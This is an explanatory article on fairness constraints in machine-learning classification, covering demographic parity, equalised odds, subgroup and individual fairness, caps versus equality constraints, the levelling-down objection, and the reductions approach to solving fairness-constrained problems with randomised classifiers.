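# Individual fairness as limits on violation rates in classification

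## What it means to bound a violation rate

In machine learning, a fairness constraint is a condition that an automated decision rule must meet in addition to being accurate. Many fairness constraints limit the frequency of an unwanted event, such as a wrong decision about a person or a large difference in treatment between two similar people. The event is called a violation, and its average frequency is the violation rate. The best-known constraints compare rates between large groups, such as women and men. Researchers have since applied the same kind of limit to subgroups, pairs of people and single people, and the stricter versions are called individual fairness.

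### Errors and groups in a loan decision

A bank must approve or refuse each loan applicant. A binary classifier is a function h that turns an applicant's features X (income, payment history, the amount requested) into a decision, where h(X) = 1 grants the loan and h(X) = 0 refuses it. The true label Y, which the bank doesn't know when it decides, is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. A false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, and the true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers who get one.

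Whether a false positive or a false negative harms a person depends on what the positive decision is. A loan applicant is harmed by a false negative, whereas a false positive harms the person when a positive decision means jail.

Each applicant also has a protected attribute A, such as race or gender, and the people who share a value of A form a protected group. Demographic parity holds when every protected group gets the positive decision equally often:

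P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1] for every group a.

Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced as a replacement, makes the same comparison separately among people with the same true label:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = y] for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

This criterion requires both equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0) across groups. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), reduces it to the average of the two signed gaps, which is a weaker condition because gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 average to zero.

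A hypothetical example shows how much the two criteria differ. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men would repay. A perfect classifier lends to those 100 people. It satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, but it breaks demographic parity because it lends to 60% of the women and 40% of the men. Now suppose the bank lends to 50 of the women who would repay and to 50 men picked at random. This satisfies demographic parity, but about 30 of those 50 men will default, and the bank refuses about half of the men who would have repaid, compared with one in six of the women. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill intent when the bank has little data on one group.

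In practice, a fairness constraint comes with a tolerance, the amount by which it may miss exact equality and still count as satisfied. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, scored classifiers in eight evaluations, two of them on lending, by their demographic parity and equalised odds differences, and followed the common research convention that a parity gap below 0.1 is broadly acceptable. This convention allows large relative differences when positive decisions are rare. If 10% of one group and 5% of another get loans, the gap is 0.05, but the second group's rate is half the first's. That is well short of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

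### Randomised classifiers

Much of the theory concerns randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier Q is a probability distribution over ordinary classifiers. For each decision the system draws one classifier h from Q and applies it, as Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) set out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. An ordinary classifier is the special case in which Q puts all its weight on a single h. Any rate of Q is the weighted sum of the rates of its members:

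rate(Q) = Σ Q(h) · rate(h), summed over all classifiers h.

Suppose one classifier has a true positive rate of 80% for women and 60% for men, and another has the reverse. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives a rate of 70% for both groups. Agarwal and colleagues allow randomisation because mixtures of classifiers can achieve combinations of accuracy and fairness that may not be available from any single classifier in the family.

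A randomised classifier assigns each loan applicant a probability of approval. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), the paper by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues that started the work on individual fairness, defines a classifier this way, as a mapping from people to distributions over outcomes. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, and *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges a "natural resistance to randomisation" for that reason. Narla encountered this variation in practice when a standard tool from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, gave different outputs on otherwise identical runs. The tool was randomising near its decision thresholds, and the variation stopped only once Narla fixed the random seed.

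### Every rate is an average

A false positive rate of 50% among men is an average over innocent men, whose individual risks can take any values that average to 50%. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary society split evenly by gender and by race (blue or green), where a positive decision means jail. Suppose each of the four combinations of gender and race contains 1,000 innocent people, and the classifier jails every innocent blue man and every innocent green woman, but no other innocent person.

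| Innocent people jailed | Blue | Green | Rate by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Rate by race | 50% | 50% | |

The false positive rate is the same for men and women, and the same for blue and green people. An auditor who checks gender and race separately therefore finds nothing wrong, even though every innocent blue man goes to jail.

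The example goes back to *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), where the classifier gives a positive label to all black men and white women and to nobody else. Demographic parity holds in that version too, since half of each gender and half of each race get the positive label. The paper also reports milder violations of the same kind when standard learning methods were run on real data.

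Checking the four combinations too would catch this classifier, but another could pass that check and still treat subgroups defined by a third attribute, such as age or religion, unfairly. Each added yes-or-no attribute also doubles the number of combinations to check. The check can't cover every conceivable subgroup, because only a perfect classifier would pass. According to the 2017 paper, the people whom a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100% by construction.

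So it is useful to know what a fairness definition averages over. Five choices recur in the literature. The table shows the version of each that equalises error rates, except for pairs, where the violation is a difference in treatment.

| Average over | A violation is | Promise to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a protected group | A wrong decision about a member | Your group as a whole suffers errors as often as other groups |
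| Members of each of many subgroups | A wrong decision about a member | The same, for every listed subgroup you belong to |
| Pairs of people | A bigger difference in treatment than the pair's dissimilarity and the tolerance allow | You are probably treated much like people similar to you, but you may be an exception |
| The classifier's random draws | A wrong decision about you in one draw | Your risk of error equals that of anyone with the same true label |
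| Many tasks faced by one person | A wrong decision about you on one task | Over many decisions, you suffer errors about as often as nearly everyone else |

A limit on violations averaged over pairs of people is not necessarily stronger than one averaged over subgroups. Dwork and colleagues' original condition required a classifier to treat every pair of people as similarly as a similarity metric demands, where the metric is a function that says how alike two people are for the task. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) relax this condition so that a small share of pairs may violate it, and they state that the relaxed version does not protect single people or small groups. In a population of 10,000, for example, one person belongs to only 0.02% of all pairs, so if 1% of pairs may be violations, a classifier could treat about 50 people badly in comparison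 with everybody else and still pass.

The condition in the fourth row is the most demanding. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a lender who repeatedly chooses among applicants while still learning who is creditworthy, and requires that a worse applicant never have a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. *Average Individual Fairness* describes the equivalent for classification, which is that everyone with a negative true label must have the same probability of a false positive. With an ordinary classifier that probability is either 0 or 1 for each person, so the classifier must jail either no innocent people or all of them. A randomised classifier can give them all the same probability between 0 and 1, for instance by tossing the same coin for everybody, but that is hardly useful. Doing better under this condition requires substantial assumptions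 about how the true labels arise.

One way to avoid this problem is to average over tasks. People who browse the web see many targeted advertisements, and pupils in New York apply to many schools. Correct decisions on some tasks can offset errors on others, so a person's error rate can be strictly between 0 and 1 even without random draws. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi use this idea to define average individual fairness, which requires these personal rates to be nearly equal for nearly everyone. The definition doesn't help someone who faces only one decision that matters.

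Group criteria are still the usual choice in practice. They need only decisions, outcomes and group membership, which an auditor can count. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that individual fairness remains rare in deployed systems, largely because a suitable measure of similarity is hard to specify. But they also conclude that meeting group criteria alone does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals.

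### Caps and equalities

Demographic parity and equalised odds are equalities: they require rates to match and leave open what the common rate should be. A cap is a different sort of constraint. It sets a level c and requires that no group's rate exceed it:

equality: rate(a) = rate(b) for all groups a and b;

cap: rate(a) ≤ c for every group a.

The difference matters because violation rates can be equal and still be very high. If the court in the blue and green society jailed every innocent person, false positive rates would be equal across genders, races, subgroups and individuals. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that equality constraints cause this kind of harm in ordinary use. They give the example of a lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first improve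 detection for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps nobody. The paper calls this levelling down. When Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell ran Fairlearn's introductory example with slightly deeper decision trees, each of the three equality constraints they tried raised the rate of the worse-off group and lowered that of the better-off group.

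Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down, or lowering the rate for the better-off group, can be justified when a good is scarce. If a bank can make only so many loans, for example, more for one group means fewer for another. Cancer detection is not scarce in this way. For such cases they propose "minimum rate constraints", which could require that at least a set share of cancers be detected in every group, and so cap the share that are missed.

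Technical papers had also proposed caps. In *Fair Regression*, the bounded group loss of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) requires the average prediction error in each group to stay below a chosen level, and no group has to get worse predictions just to match the group that is hardest to predict. *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (2022) applies the limit separately for each true label, which gives a capped version of equalised odds. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) use the term "rate constraint" both for requirements that groups be equal, such as equal accuracy, and for limits, such as minimum accuracy. They warn that when some groups are much harder to classify than others, a degenerate classifier may be the only way to equalise the groups.

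A cap on a group's overall error rate may be impossible for any available classifier to meet. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu consider this useful to know because it indicates that the group needs more data or better features. Demographic parity and equalised odds, by contrast, can always be satisfied by a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, even though such a classifier is useless. A cap on only one type of error is also easy to meet, since a court that jails nobody has no false positives.

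The choice between a cap and an equality is separate from the choice of what to average over, and a cap on a group's rate still does little to protect a single member. It does limit the rate for large subgroups. If a subgroup makes up a share s of the innocent people in a group, and the group's false positive rate is at most c, then the subgroup's own rate is at most c/s, because at worst all the group's errors fall on the subgroup. Blue men are half of the innocent men in the example, so a 5% cap for men would limit the rate among innocent blue men to 10%, where the equality allowed 100%. For one man among the 2,000, the formula gives 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

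## Group parity as linear constraints on a randomised classifier

Demographic parity, equalised odds and caps on error rates all limit averages of a classifier's decisions over fixed sets of people. Agarwal and colleagues write such constraints in a single form:

Mμ(Q) ≤ c.

Here μ(Q) is a list of averages for the randomised classifier Q, such as the share of women who get a loan. Each row of the matrix M adds and subtracts some of those averages, and the matching entry in the list c sets a limit on the result. The goal is to find the Q with the lowest error among those that satisfy every constraint.

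### The rows for two groups

For two groups, a and b, demographic parity involves three averages: the share of each group that gets the positive decision, rate(a) and rate(b), and the share of the whole population that does, rate(all). Parity requires rate(a) and rate(b) each to equal rate(all). The form only allows "at most" constraints, so each equality becomes two inequalities, one in each direction, and M has four rows.

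| Constraint | rate(a) | rate(b) | rate(all) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is not too far above the overall rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | c |
| a is not too far below it | −1 | 0 | 1 | c |
| b is not too far above the overall rate | 0 | 1 | −1 | c |
| b is not too far below it | 0 | −1 | 1 | c |

Setting c to zero requires exact parity. A positive c allows each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by up to c, so the gap between the two groups can be larger than c. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate lies halfway between their rates, so a tolerance of 5 percentage points permits a gap of 10.

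Equalised odds takes eight rows. Four of them concern false positive rates (FPR):

FPR(a) − FPR(all) ≤ c and FPR(all) − FPR(a) ≤ c;

FPR(b) − FPR(all) ≤ c and FPR(all) − FPR(b) ≤ c.

FPR(all) is the false positive rate among everyone whose true label is negative. The other four rows have the same form but use true positive rates. Each row can have its own tolerance, so a court that worries most about jailing innocent people could set a tighter one for false positives. A cap on each group's error rate, error(a) ≤ c, needs only one row per group, whose only nonzero entry is a 1.

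Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, apply the same approach to decisions with many possible answers, and to limits on how often a system may abstain or how often a new classifier may disagree with the one it replaces. They also cover the case where the bank can't see an applicant's group when it decides. Each approval then counts towards a group in proportion to how likely the applicant is to belong to it. An approval adds P(group | applicant)/P(group) − 1 to the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate, before averaging over all applicants. If the group is half the population and the applicant has an 80% chance of belonging to it, the approval adds 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6.

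### Why mixing makes the problem linear

Once the data are fixed, the error and rates of each ordinary classifier h are fixed too. The unknowns are the probabilities Q(h). The error of Q and the averages in μ(Q) are sums of the individual classifiers' values, weighted by these probabilities. The task is therefore a linear program that minimises the error while keeping several other weighted sums within their limits, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Any local optimum of a linear program is also a global optimum.

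Tossing a coin to choose between two classifiers averages their approval rates, but averaging their parameters has no such predictable effect. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns more than some threshold, and that in one group 90% of people earn over $20,000, 80% over $30,000 and 10% over $40,000. If the bank tosses a coin to choose between the $20,000 and $40,000 thresholds, it approves 50% of the group on average. If it uses the threshold halfway between them, $30,000, it approves 80%.

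The drawback is that Q needs a weight for every classifier in the family, and most families are infinite. In practice, algorithms build Q from a limited number of classifiers, trained one at a time.

### Which criteria fit

Each average in μ has the form E[g | 𝓔]. The quantity g can depend on the decision, as "got a loan" and "got a wrong decision" both do. The event 𝓔 picks out the people to average over, and it can depend on their features, group and true label, but not on the decision.

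Predictive parity is an exception to this rule. It requires that, among the people who get the positive decision, the same share of each group turn out to deserve it. For a bank, approved applicants must repay equally often in every group. But which applicants are approved depends on the classifier. Suppose one classifier approves 10 members of a group, 9 of whom repay, and another approves 90, 45 of whom repay. Their repayment rates are 90% and 50%. An even mixture approves 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay. Its repayment rate is therefore 54%, rather than the 70% given by averaging the two rates, because the second classifier approves far more people.

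Calibration requires that people with the same risk score have the same rate of actual outcomes in every group. It cannot be written as linear constraints for the same reason, since the score is the classifier's own output. Equal accuracy can be written this way, as can equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns true positive rates. Agarwal and colleagues say the same of treatment equality, which compares the groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives, but they omit the details. Their claim looks doubtful, because both counts in that ratio change with the classifier.

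The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, involved one criterion of each kind. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found the tool falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that Black and white defendants with high risk scores reoffended at the same rate. Linear constraints can equalise the false positive rates that ProPublica compared, but not the reoffending rates that Northpointe compared.

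Fixed levels are easier than comparisons here. A bank could require that at least 80% of the loans in each group be repaid, because this amounts to

(share of the group who get a loan and repay) − 0.8 × (share of the group who get a loan) ≥ 0,

and both of those shares are averages over the whole group. What doesn't fit is a requirement that two such ratios be equal at some level that nobody has set in advance.

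It is also possible to put the rows for several criteria into one matrix, though the result may be useless. Suppose a classifier must satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds exactly. If a share s of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is

s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

Equalised odds requires the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to each be the same in both groups. If the groups differ in s, their approval rates can match only if TPR = FPR, which means the bank approves future defaulters at the same rate as people who would repay.

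### What a mixture can gain

Suppose a bank has two classifiers to choose from and will accept a gap of at most 10 points between two groups' approval rates.

| | Group a approved | Group b approved | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 10% |
| Classifier 2 | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 18% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 14% |
| Classifier 1 a quarter of the time | 45% | 45% | 0 points | 16% |

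Classifier 1 is more accurate, but its gap is too large, so the best single classifier that meets the constraint is classifier 2, with 18% error. If the bank uses classifier 1 with probability q, group a's lead is 30q − 10(1 − q) = 40q − 10 points, and the error is 18 − 8q per cent. The error falls as q rises, so the bank does best at q = 0.5, where the lead reaches the 10-point limit and the error is 14%. A mixture can also achieve exact parity, which neither classifier does alone, at q = 0.25 with 16% error.

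The mixture satisfies the constraint only on average, and half of its decisions come from a classifier with a 30-point gap. A bank that refuses to decide loans by chance has to pick one row from the top half of the table and accept either 18% error or a gap three times as large as it wanted.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2022), by Deshpande and a different Agarwal, shows how much randomising can help when the choice isn't limited to two classifiers. It allows any decision rule, including rules that use group membership. Its example is equivalent to a lending problem in which four of every eight applicants belong to an advantaged group and four to a disadvantaged group. The four advantaged applicants look identical on paper, and three of them would repay. Two of the disadvantaged applicants look promising, though only one of those two would repay,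 and the remaining two would both default.

The advantaged applicants are identical, so a deterministic classifier must approve all of them or none. Demographic parity then requires it to do the same for the disadvantaged group, and either way half the decisions are wrong. A randomised classifier can approve each advantaged applicant with probability 1/2 and always approve the two promising applicants from the other group. On average, both groups then have an approval rate of 50%, and only three decisions in eight are wrong.

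Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate rule under demographic parity always ranks the members of each group by their probability of repaying and approves the same top fraction r of each group. It needs to randomise only among people tied at the cut-off, who form at most one set of lookalikes per group. As r rises, the error falls and then rises (in the example, from 50% at r = 0 to 37.5% at r = 0.5 and back to 50% at r = 1), so the best r is easy to find. They prove similar results for equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates, with a separate cut-off for each group.

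So the advantage comes from ties. If every applicant has a different score and no one of them makes up much of the population, the cut-off can go almost anywhere, which leaves little to randomise. Chzhen and colleagues reach a compatible result for their more general problem. If some classifier satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the best classifier randomises only between answers that tie once penalties for the constraints are included. But these theorems consider all possible decision rules. A bank with a small family of classifiers, as in the table above, may gain from mixing them even when its applicants' scores are all different. Without a fairness constraint, mixing never helps, because a mixture's error is an average of its members' errors and the best member does at least as well.

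### Equalities, caps and the lowest feasible cap

Suppose a classifier makes errors on 5% of group a and 20% of group b, and nobody knows how to lower group b's error rate. The classifier already satisfies a cap of 20% on each group's error rate, so the cap gives the developer no reason to change it. If the two rates must be equal, the developer has to raise group a's to 20%. A randomised classifier that sees group membership could do this by reversing one in six of its decisions about group a at random, since 5% + (1/6) × 90% = 20%.

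In the constraint matrix, the row for a cap on a group's error has a single positive entry, so the only way to satisfy it is to lower that group's error. Rows that compare groups also have a negative entry, so raising another group's error helps to satisfy them. These signs also affect training, because algorithms for such problems turn the constraints into weights on the training examples. Caps never produce negative weights, but Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that equality constraints on error can. A negative weight rewards the learner for misclassifying a person.

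Who should choose the level of the cap? One answer is to make it as low as possible. Minimax group fairness asks for the classifier whose worst group error is smallest:

minimise, over Q, the largest of error(1), …, error(K) for the K groups.

This is the same as finding the lowest γ for which some Q satisfies error(k) ≤ γ in every group. The groups may overlap, so race, sex and their combinations can all be included. The classifier doesn't need group membership as an input at prediction time.

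No group can do worse under minimax than under equal errors. If some classifier gives every group the same error e, the minimax classifier's largest group error is at most e, so every group's error is at most e. Diana and colleagues found an example in the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex. Their minimax classifier's group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. A classifier they trained to equalise errors, using the same type of underlying model, had errors of 38–39% in all groups. These results are on the training data, and neither method can minimise classification error exactly, so part of the difference may be due to the training method rather than the criteria.

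With only two groups, minimax and equality often give the same result. Minimax raises group a's error as long as doing so reduces group b's higher error, stopping when the two are equal. The two criteria differ when group b's error is as low as it can go and group a's is still lower, as in the example of 5% and 20%. With more groups, minimax usually equalises the worst two or so errors and leaves the others lower.

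Minimax will therefore trade any loss to the better-off groups for the smallest gain to the worst-off one. For example, it would raise group a's error from 5% to 19% to bring group b's down from 20% to 19%. Because of this problem, Diana and colleagues offer a second version, in which the developer sets γ somewhat above the minimum and minimises overall error subject to that cap. They note that a small increase in γ can sometimes reduce overall error a lot.

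Minimax can also leave ties. With three groups, errors of 20%, 15% and 5% have the same maximum as errors of 20%, 8% and 5%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks ties by minimising the highest group error first, then the second highest among the solutions that remain, and so on.

When only false positive rates are capped, a cap of zero is always feasible, so someone has to choose the level. In the COMPAS data, the classifier with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the group where that rate was highest. When Diana and colleagues capped the rate at 5% in every group, overall error was 39%, and at a cap of zero it was 44%.

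### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "levelling-down objection" to the complaint that equality can make some people worse off and nobody better off. According to Lang, in *Levelling down revisited*, Parfit directed it at telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. This view seems to imply that making better-off people worse off is an improvement in at least one respect. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, trace group fairness metrics to egalitarian ideas and describe the objection alongside a rival principle, maximin, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Minimax fairness applies this principle to errors.

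A defender of parity can answer that inequality matters because of how it comes about or because an institution owes people equal treatment, not because of which outcomes are best. On this deontic view, a court that jails innocent people of one race more often than those of another wrongs the first group, whatever we think of the resulting distribution. This seems to justify the complaint about unequal rates, but it is a much weaker defence of requiring parity, since a court could meet that requirement by jailing more innocent people of the second race, which would wrong them too.

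O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the most plausible kinds of egalitarianism are neither straightforwardly telic nor straightforwardly deontic, and that the levelling-down objection has attracted misconceptions. He thinks we first need an account of the various ways inequality can be bad. Kong supplies one for machine learning. She argues that most research on fairness focuses on how benefits are distributed, and so can't explain what is wrong with systems that reinforce a ranking of people into superior and inferior groups. If a gap in error rates reinforces such a ranking, closing it may help the lower-ranked group even if their own error rate stays the same, so levelling down could benefit someone. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but it is more plausible for a system that publicly misidentifies people of one race than for a cancer screening tool.

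The strength of the objection also depends on what people have a claim to. In one example from Weerts and colleagues, a medical model decides who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Every patient benefits from an accurate prediction, so the objection applies fully. The objection is weak for their hiring model, which allocates a limited number of interviews, for the same reason it is weak for scarce loans.

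There is also a practical argument for equalities. If a developer must close a gap and loses accuracy by doing it the easy way, they have a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. With a cap, that reason disappears once the classifier meets it, even if one group's error is four times the other's.

The two kinds of constraint answer two kinds of complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls comparative and non-comparative. If a group objects that a classifier makes more mistakes about it than about another group, the complaint is comparative, and only an equality answers it. If the group objects that the classifier makes too many mistakes about it, the complaint is non-comparative and calls for a cap. The matrix can hold rows of both kinds, which lets a developer require parity while ruling out levelling down. In the example of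 5% and 20%, the developer would keep the equality and add a cap of 5% on group a's error, so group b's error would have to come down. If no classifier in the family meets both constraints, the problem has no solution, and the developer knows that the errors can be equalised only by raising group a's above 5%.

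## Solving the constrained problem

Agarwal and colleagues solve the linear program without listing every classifier in the family. They use a reduction, which means they repeatedly call a solver for a different problem, in this case ordinary classification with a separate cost for each decision on each training example. Many standard learning algorithms can handle such costs, and the learner needs no information about fairness or protected groups.

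### A price for each violation

The method charges for violations instead of forbidding them. Each constraint k gets a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0, which is the price of breaking it. The total bill for a randomised classifier Q, known as the Lagrangian, is

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ · (rowₖ(Q) − cₖ), summed over all constraints k,

where rowₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k and cₖ is its limit. With a multiplier of 0.1, breaking a constraint by one percentage point costs as much as a tenth of a point of error.

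Agarwal and colleagues find the multipliers by treating the problem as a game between two players. The learner chooses Q to minimize the error plus the constraint violations, each weighted by its multiplier. The other player chooses the multipliers to maximize the same total, but their sum can't exceed a bound B. If Q violates some constraint, the second player's best response is to put all of B on the constraint that Q violates most. If Q satisfies every constraint, the best response is to set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves only the error. So when B is large, the learner does best by looking for low error without violations, which is the original problem. Later work uses the same game for subgroups, for people's judgements about who is similar, and for people who face many decisions.

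The bank example from the previous section shows how the game produces a mixture. Classifier 1 has 10% error and exceeds the limit on group a's lead by 20 points, while classifier 2 has 18% error and is 20 points below the limit. If each point above the limit adds λ to a classifier's error and each point below it subtracts λ, the totals are 10 + 20λ and 18 − 20λ, which both equal 14 at λ = 0.2.

If the multiplier on the constraint is below 0.2, the learner picks classifier 1, which breaks the constraint, so the multiplier goes up. If it is above 0.2, the learner picks classifier 2 and the multiplier comes down. The multiplier eventually hovers around 0.2 while the learner alternates between the two classifiers about equally often. The average of its choices is the even mixture, which is the best the bank can do.

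### One round for demographic parity

Each round starts with a set of multipliers and trains one classifier against them. For demographic parity, the prices of a group's two constraints partly cancel, so what matters is the net multiplier λ(g), the price of being too far above the overall rate minus the price of being too far below it. Approving a member of group g then has an extra cost of

λ(g) / share(g) − (sum of the net multipliers of all groups),

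where share(g) is the group's share of the training data.

If two equally large groups have net multipliers of 0.1 for group a and 0 for group b, the extra cost of accepting someone is 0.1/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 in group a and 0/0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1 in group b, on a scale where a wrong decision has a cost of 1.

We can check this by counting. With 100 people in each group, one more approval in group a raises that group's rate by 1 point and the overall rate by half a point, so group a moves half a point further above the overall rate. At a multiplier of 0.1, this counts as 0.05 points of error, a tenth of what one wrong decision among the 200 people adds. One more approval in group b raises the overall rate by half a point but leaves group a's rate unchanged, so the penalty falls by 0.05 points.

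The learner receives these costs as a label and a weight for each person. The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs.

| Training example | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay | 1 | 0.1 | Approve | 0.9 |
| Group a, would default | 0 | 1.1 | Refuse | 1.1 |
| Group b, would repay | 1 | −0.1 | Approve | 1.1 |
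| Group b, would default | 0 | 0.9 | Refuse | 0.9 |

With these penalties, the labels are still the true ones and only the weights have changed. If approving a member of group a carried an extra penalty of 1.2, refusing someone in that group who would repay would have the lower total penalty, and the learner would train on a false label with a weight of 0.2.

The learner returns the classifier with the lowest total cost. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and this classifier approves 55% of group a and 35% of group b, for an overall rate of 45%. Group a is 10 points above the overall rate, which breaks its "too far above" constraint by 5 points. It satisfies its "too far below" constraint with 15 points to spare.

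The exponentiated-gradient step then changes the prices. Each constraint has a running score θₖ, which starts at zero. After each round the algorithm adds η · (rowₖ − cₖ) to it, where η is a step size, and sets

λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)), with the sum over all constraints j.

With η = 2, the "too far above" score for group a rises by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which multiplies exp(θₖ) by about 1.11. The "too far below" score falls by 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which multiplies it by about 0.74. The division keeps the sum of the Lagrange multipliers within its limit. The extra 1 in the denominator lets all the multipliers fall towards zero if the classifiers keep satisfying every constraint.

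In the first round, all the scores are zero and all the Lagrange multipliers are equal. For demographic parity, the multipliers cancel, so the first classifier is the one that ordinary training would produce.

### Averaging and stopping

After t rounds, Q gives equal weight to each of the t classifiers, and the algorithm averages the multipliers too. It then checks how much either player could gain by switching while the other keeps to its average. It does this by training one more classifier against the average multipliers for the learner, and by finding the constraint that Q violates most for the other player. The algorithm stops when neither could gain more than a chosen amount ν.

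A bank that doesn't want to randomise can use a grid search instead. It trains one classifier for each of a range of multipliers and keeps the one with the best balance of error and fairness. With two groups, demographic parity requires varying only one number, because the added penalty for one group determines the other's (if the groups are equally large, 0.1 for one means −0.1 for the other). Equalised odds requires two. With four groups, the search varies three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

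### What the theory guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm stops after at most

4ρ²B² ln(K + 1) / ν² rounds,

where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the most by which any single classifier can miss a limit. For demographic parity ρ is at most 2. The error of the resulting Q on the training data is at most 2ν above that of the best randomised classifier that satisfies the constraints. Q itself may break each constraint by up to (1 + 2ν)/B.

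These bounds are loose. With B = 20 and ν = 0.05, the overshoot is at most 1.1/20, or 5.5 percentage points. For two groups, the limit on the number of rounds is then 16 × 20² × ln 5 / 0.05², about 4.1 million, and every round trains a classifier. The check on ν usually lets the algorithm stop far earlier, but a user who wants both tight fairness and a proof in advance needs many rounds of training.

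Sampling error also matters, because the training data are only a sample of the people the classifier will be used on. For most families of classifiers, it adds a term to the error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The extra term for a fairness constraint shrinks like 1/√nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of training examples from the group that the constraint covers. A bank with 100,000 training examples but only 400 from a small group can therefore measure its overall error well and still be wrong by several percentage points about that group's approval rate.

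### Tests on four datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four datasets, training on 75% of each and testing on the rest.

| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

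The underlying learners were logistic regression and boosted decision trees. One baseline was the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained classifier's scores separately for each group. The baselines for demographic parity also included reweighting the training examples to remove the association between group and label, and relabelling the examples closest to the decision boundary.

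The reduction matched or beat relabelling, reweighting and post-processing, up to statistical uncertainty. Relabelling was often worse than another method on both error and fairness, and reweighting often left a large disparity. Post-processing removed essentially all of the disparity but sometimes had higher error than the reduction at a similar disparity. Nearly every method could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where error rose the most in relative terms.

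Post-processing requires a person's group membership at decision time, but the reduction doesn't. To keep the comparison even, Agarwal and colleagues gave every method access to the protected attribute. Their results therefore don't measure how much accuracy the reduction would lose in the more common case where a lender can't use race or gender.

### Adjusting a trained model's scores

The worked round suggests a shortcut. Suppose a model estimates that an applicant will repay with probability p. Refusing has an expected cost of p, and approving has an expected cost of 1 − p plus the group's extra cost. With extra costs of 0.1 and −0.1, the bank should approve members of group a when p is above 0.55 and members of group b when it is above 0.45. If the estimates are good, the bank only has to find the right cut-offs, without retraining anything.

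LinearPost, the method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024), finds them with a linear program. It first trains ordinary models to estimate each person's label and, if necessary, their group. It then takes a sample of people, who needn't have labels, and treats the probability of each decision for each person as an unknown. The program minimises the expected error while requiring that each person's probabilities add up to 1 and that each group's approval rate lie within α/2 of a common centre, which the program also chooses. Any two groups' rates are then at most α apart.

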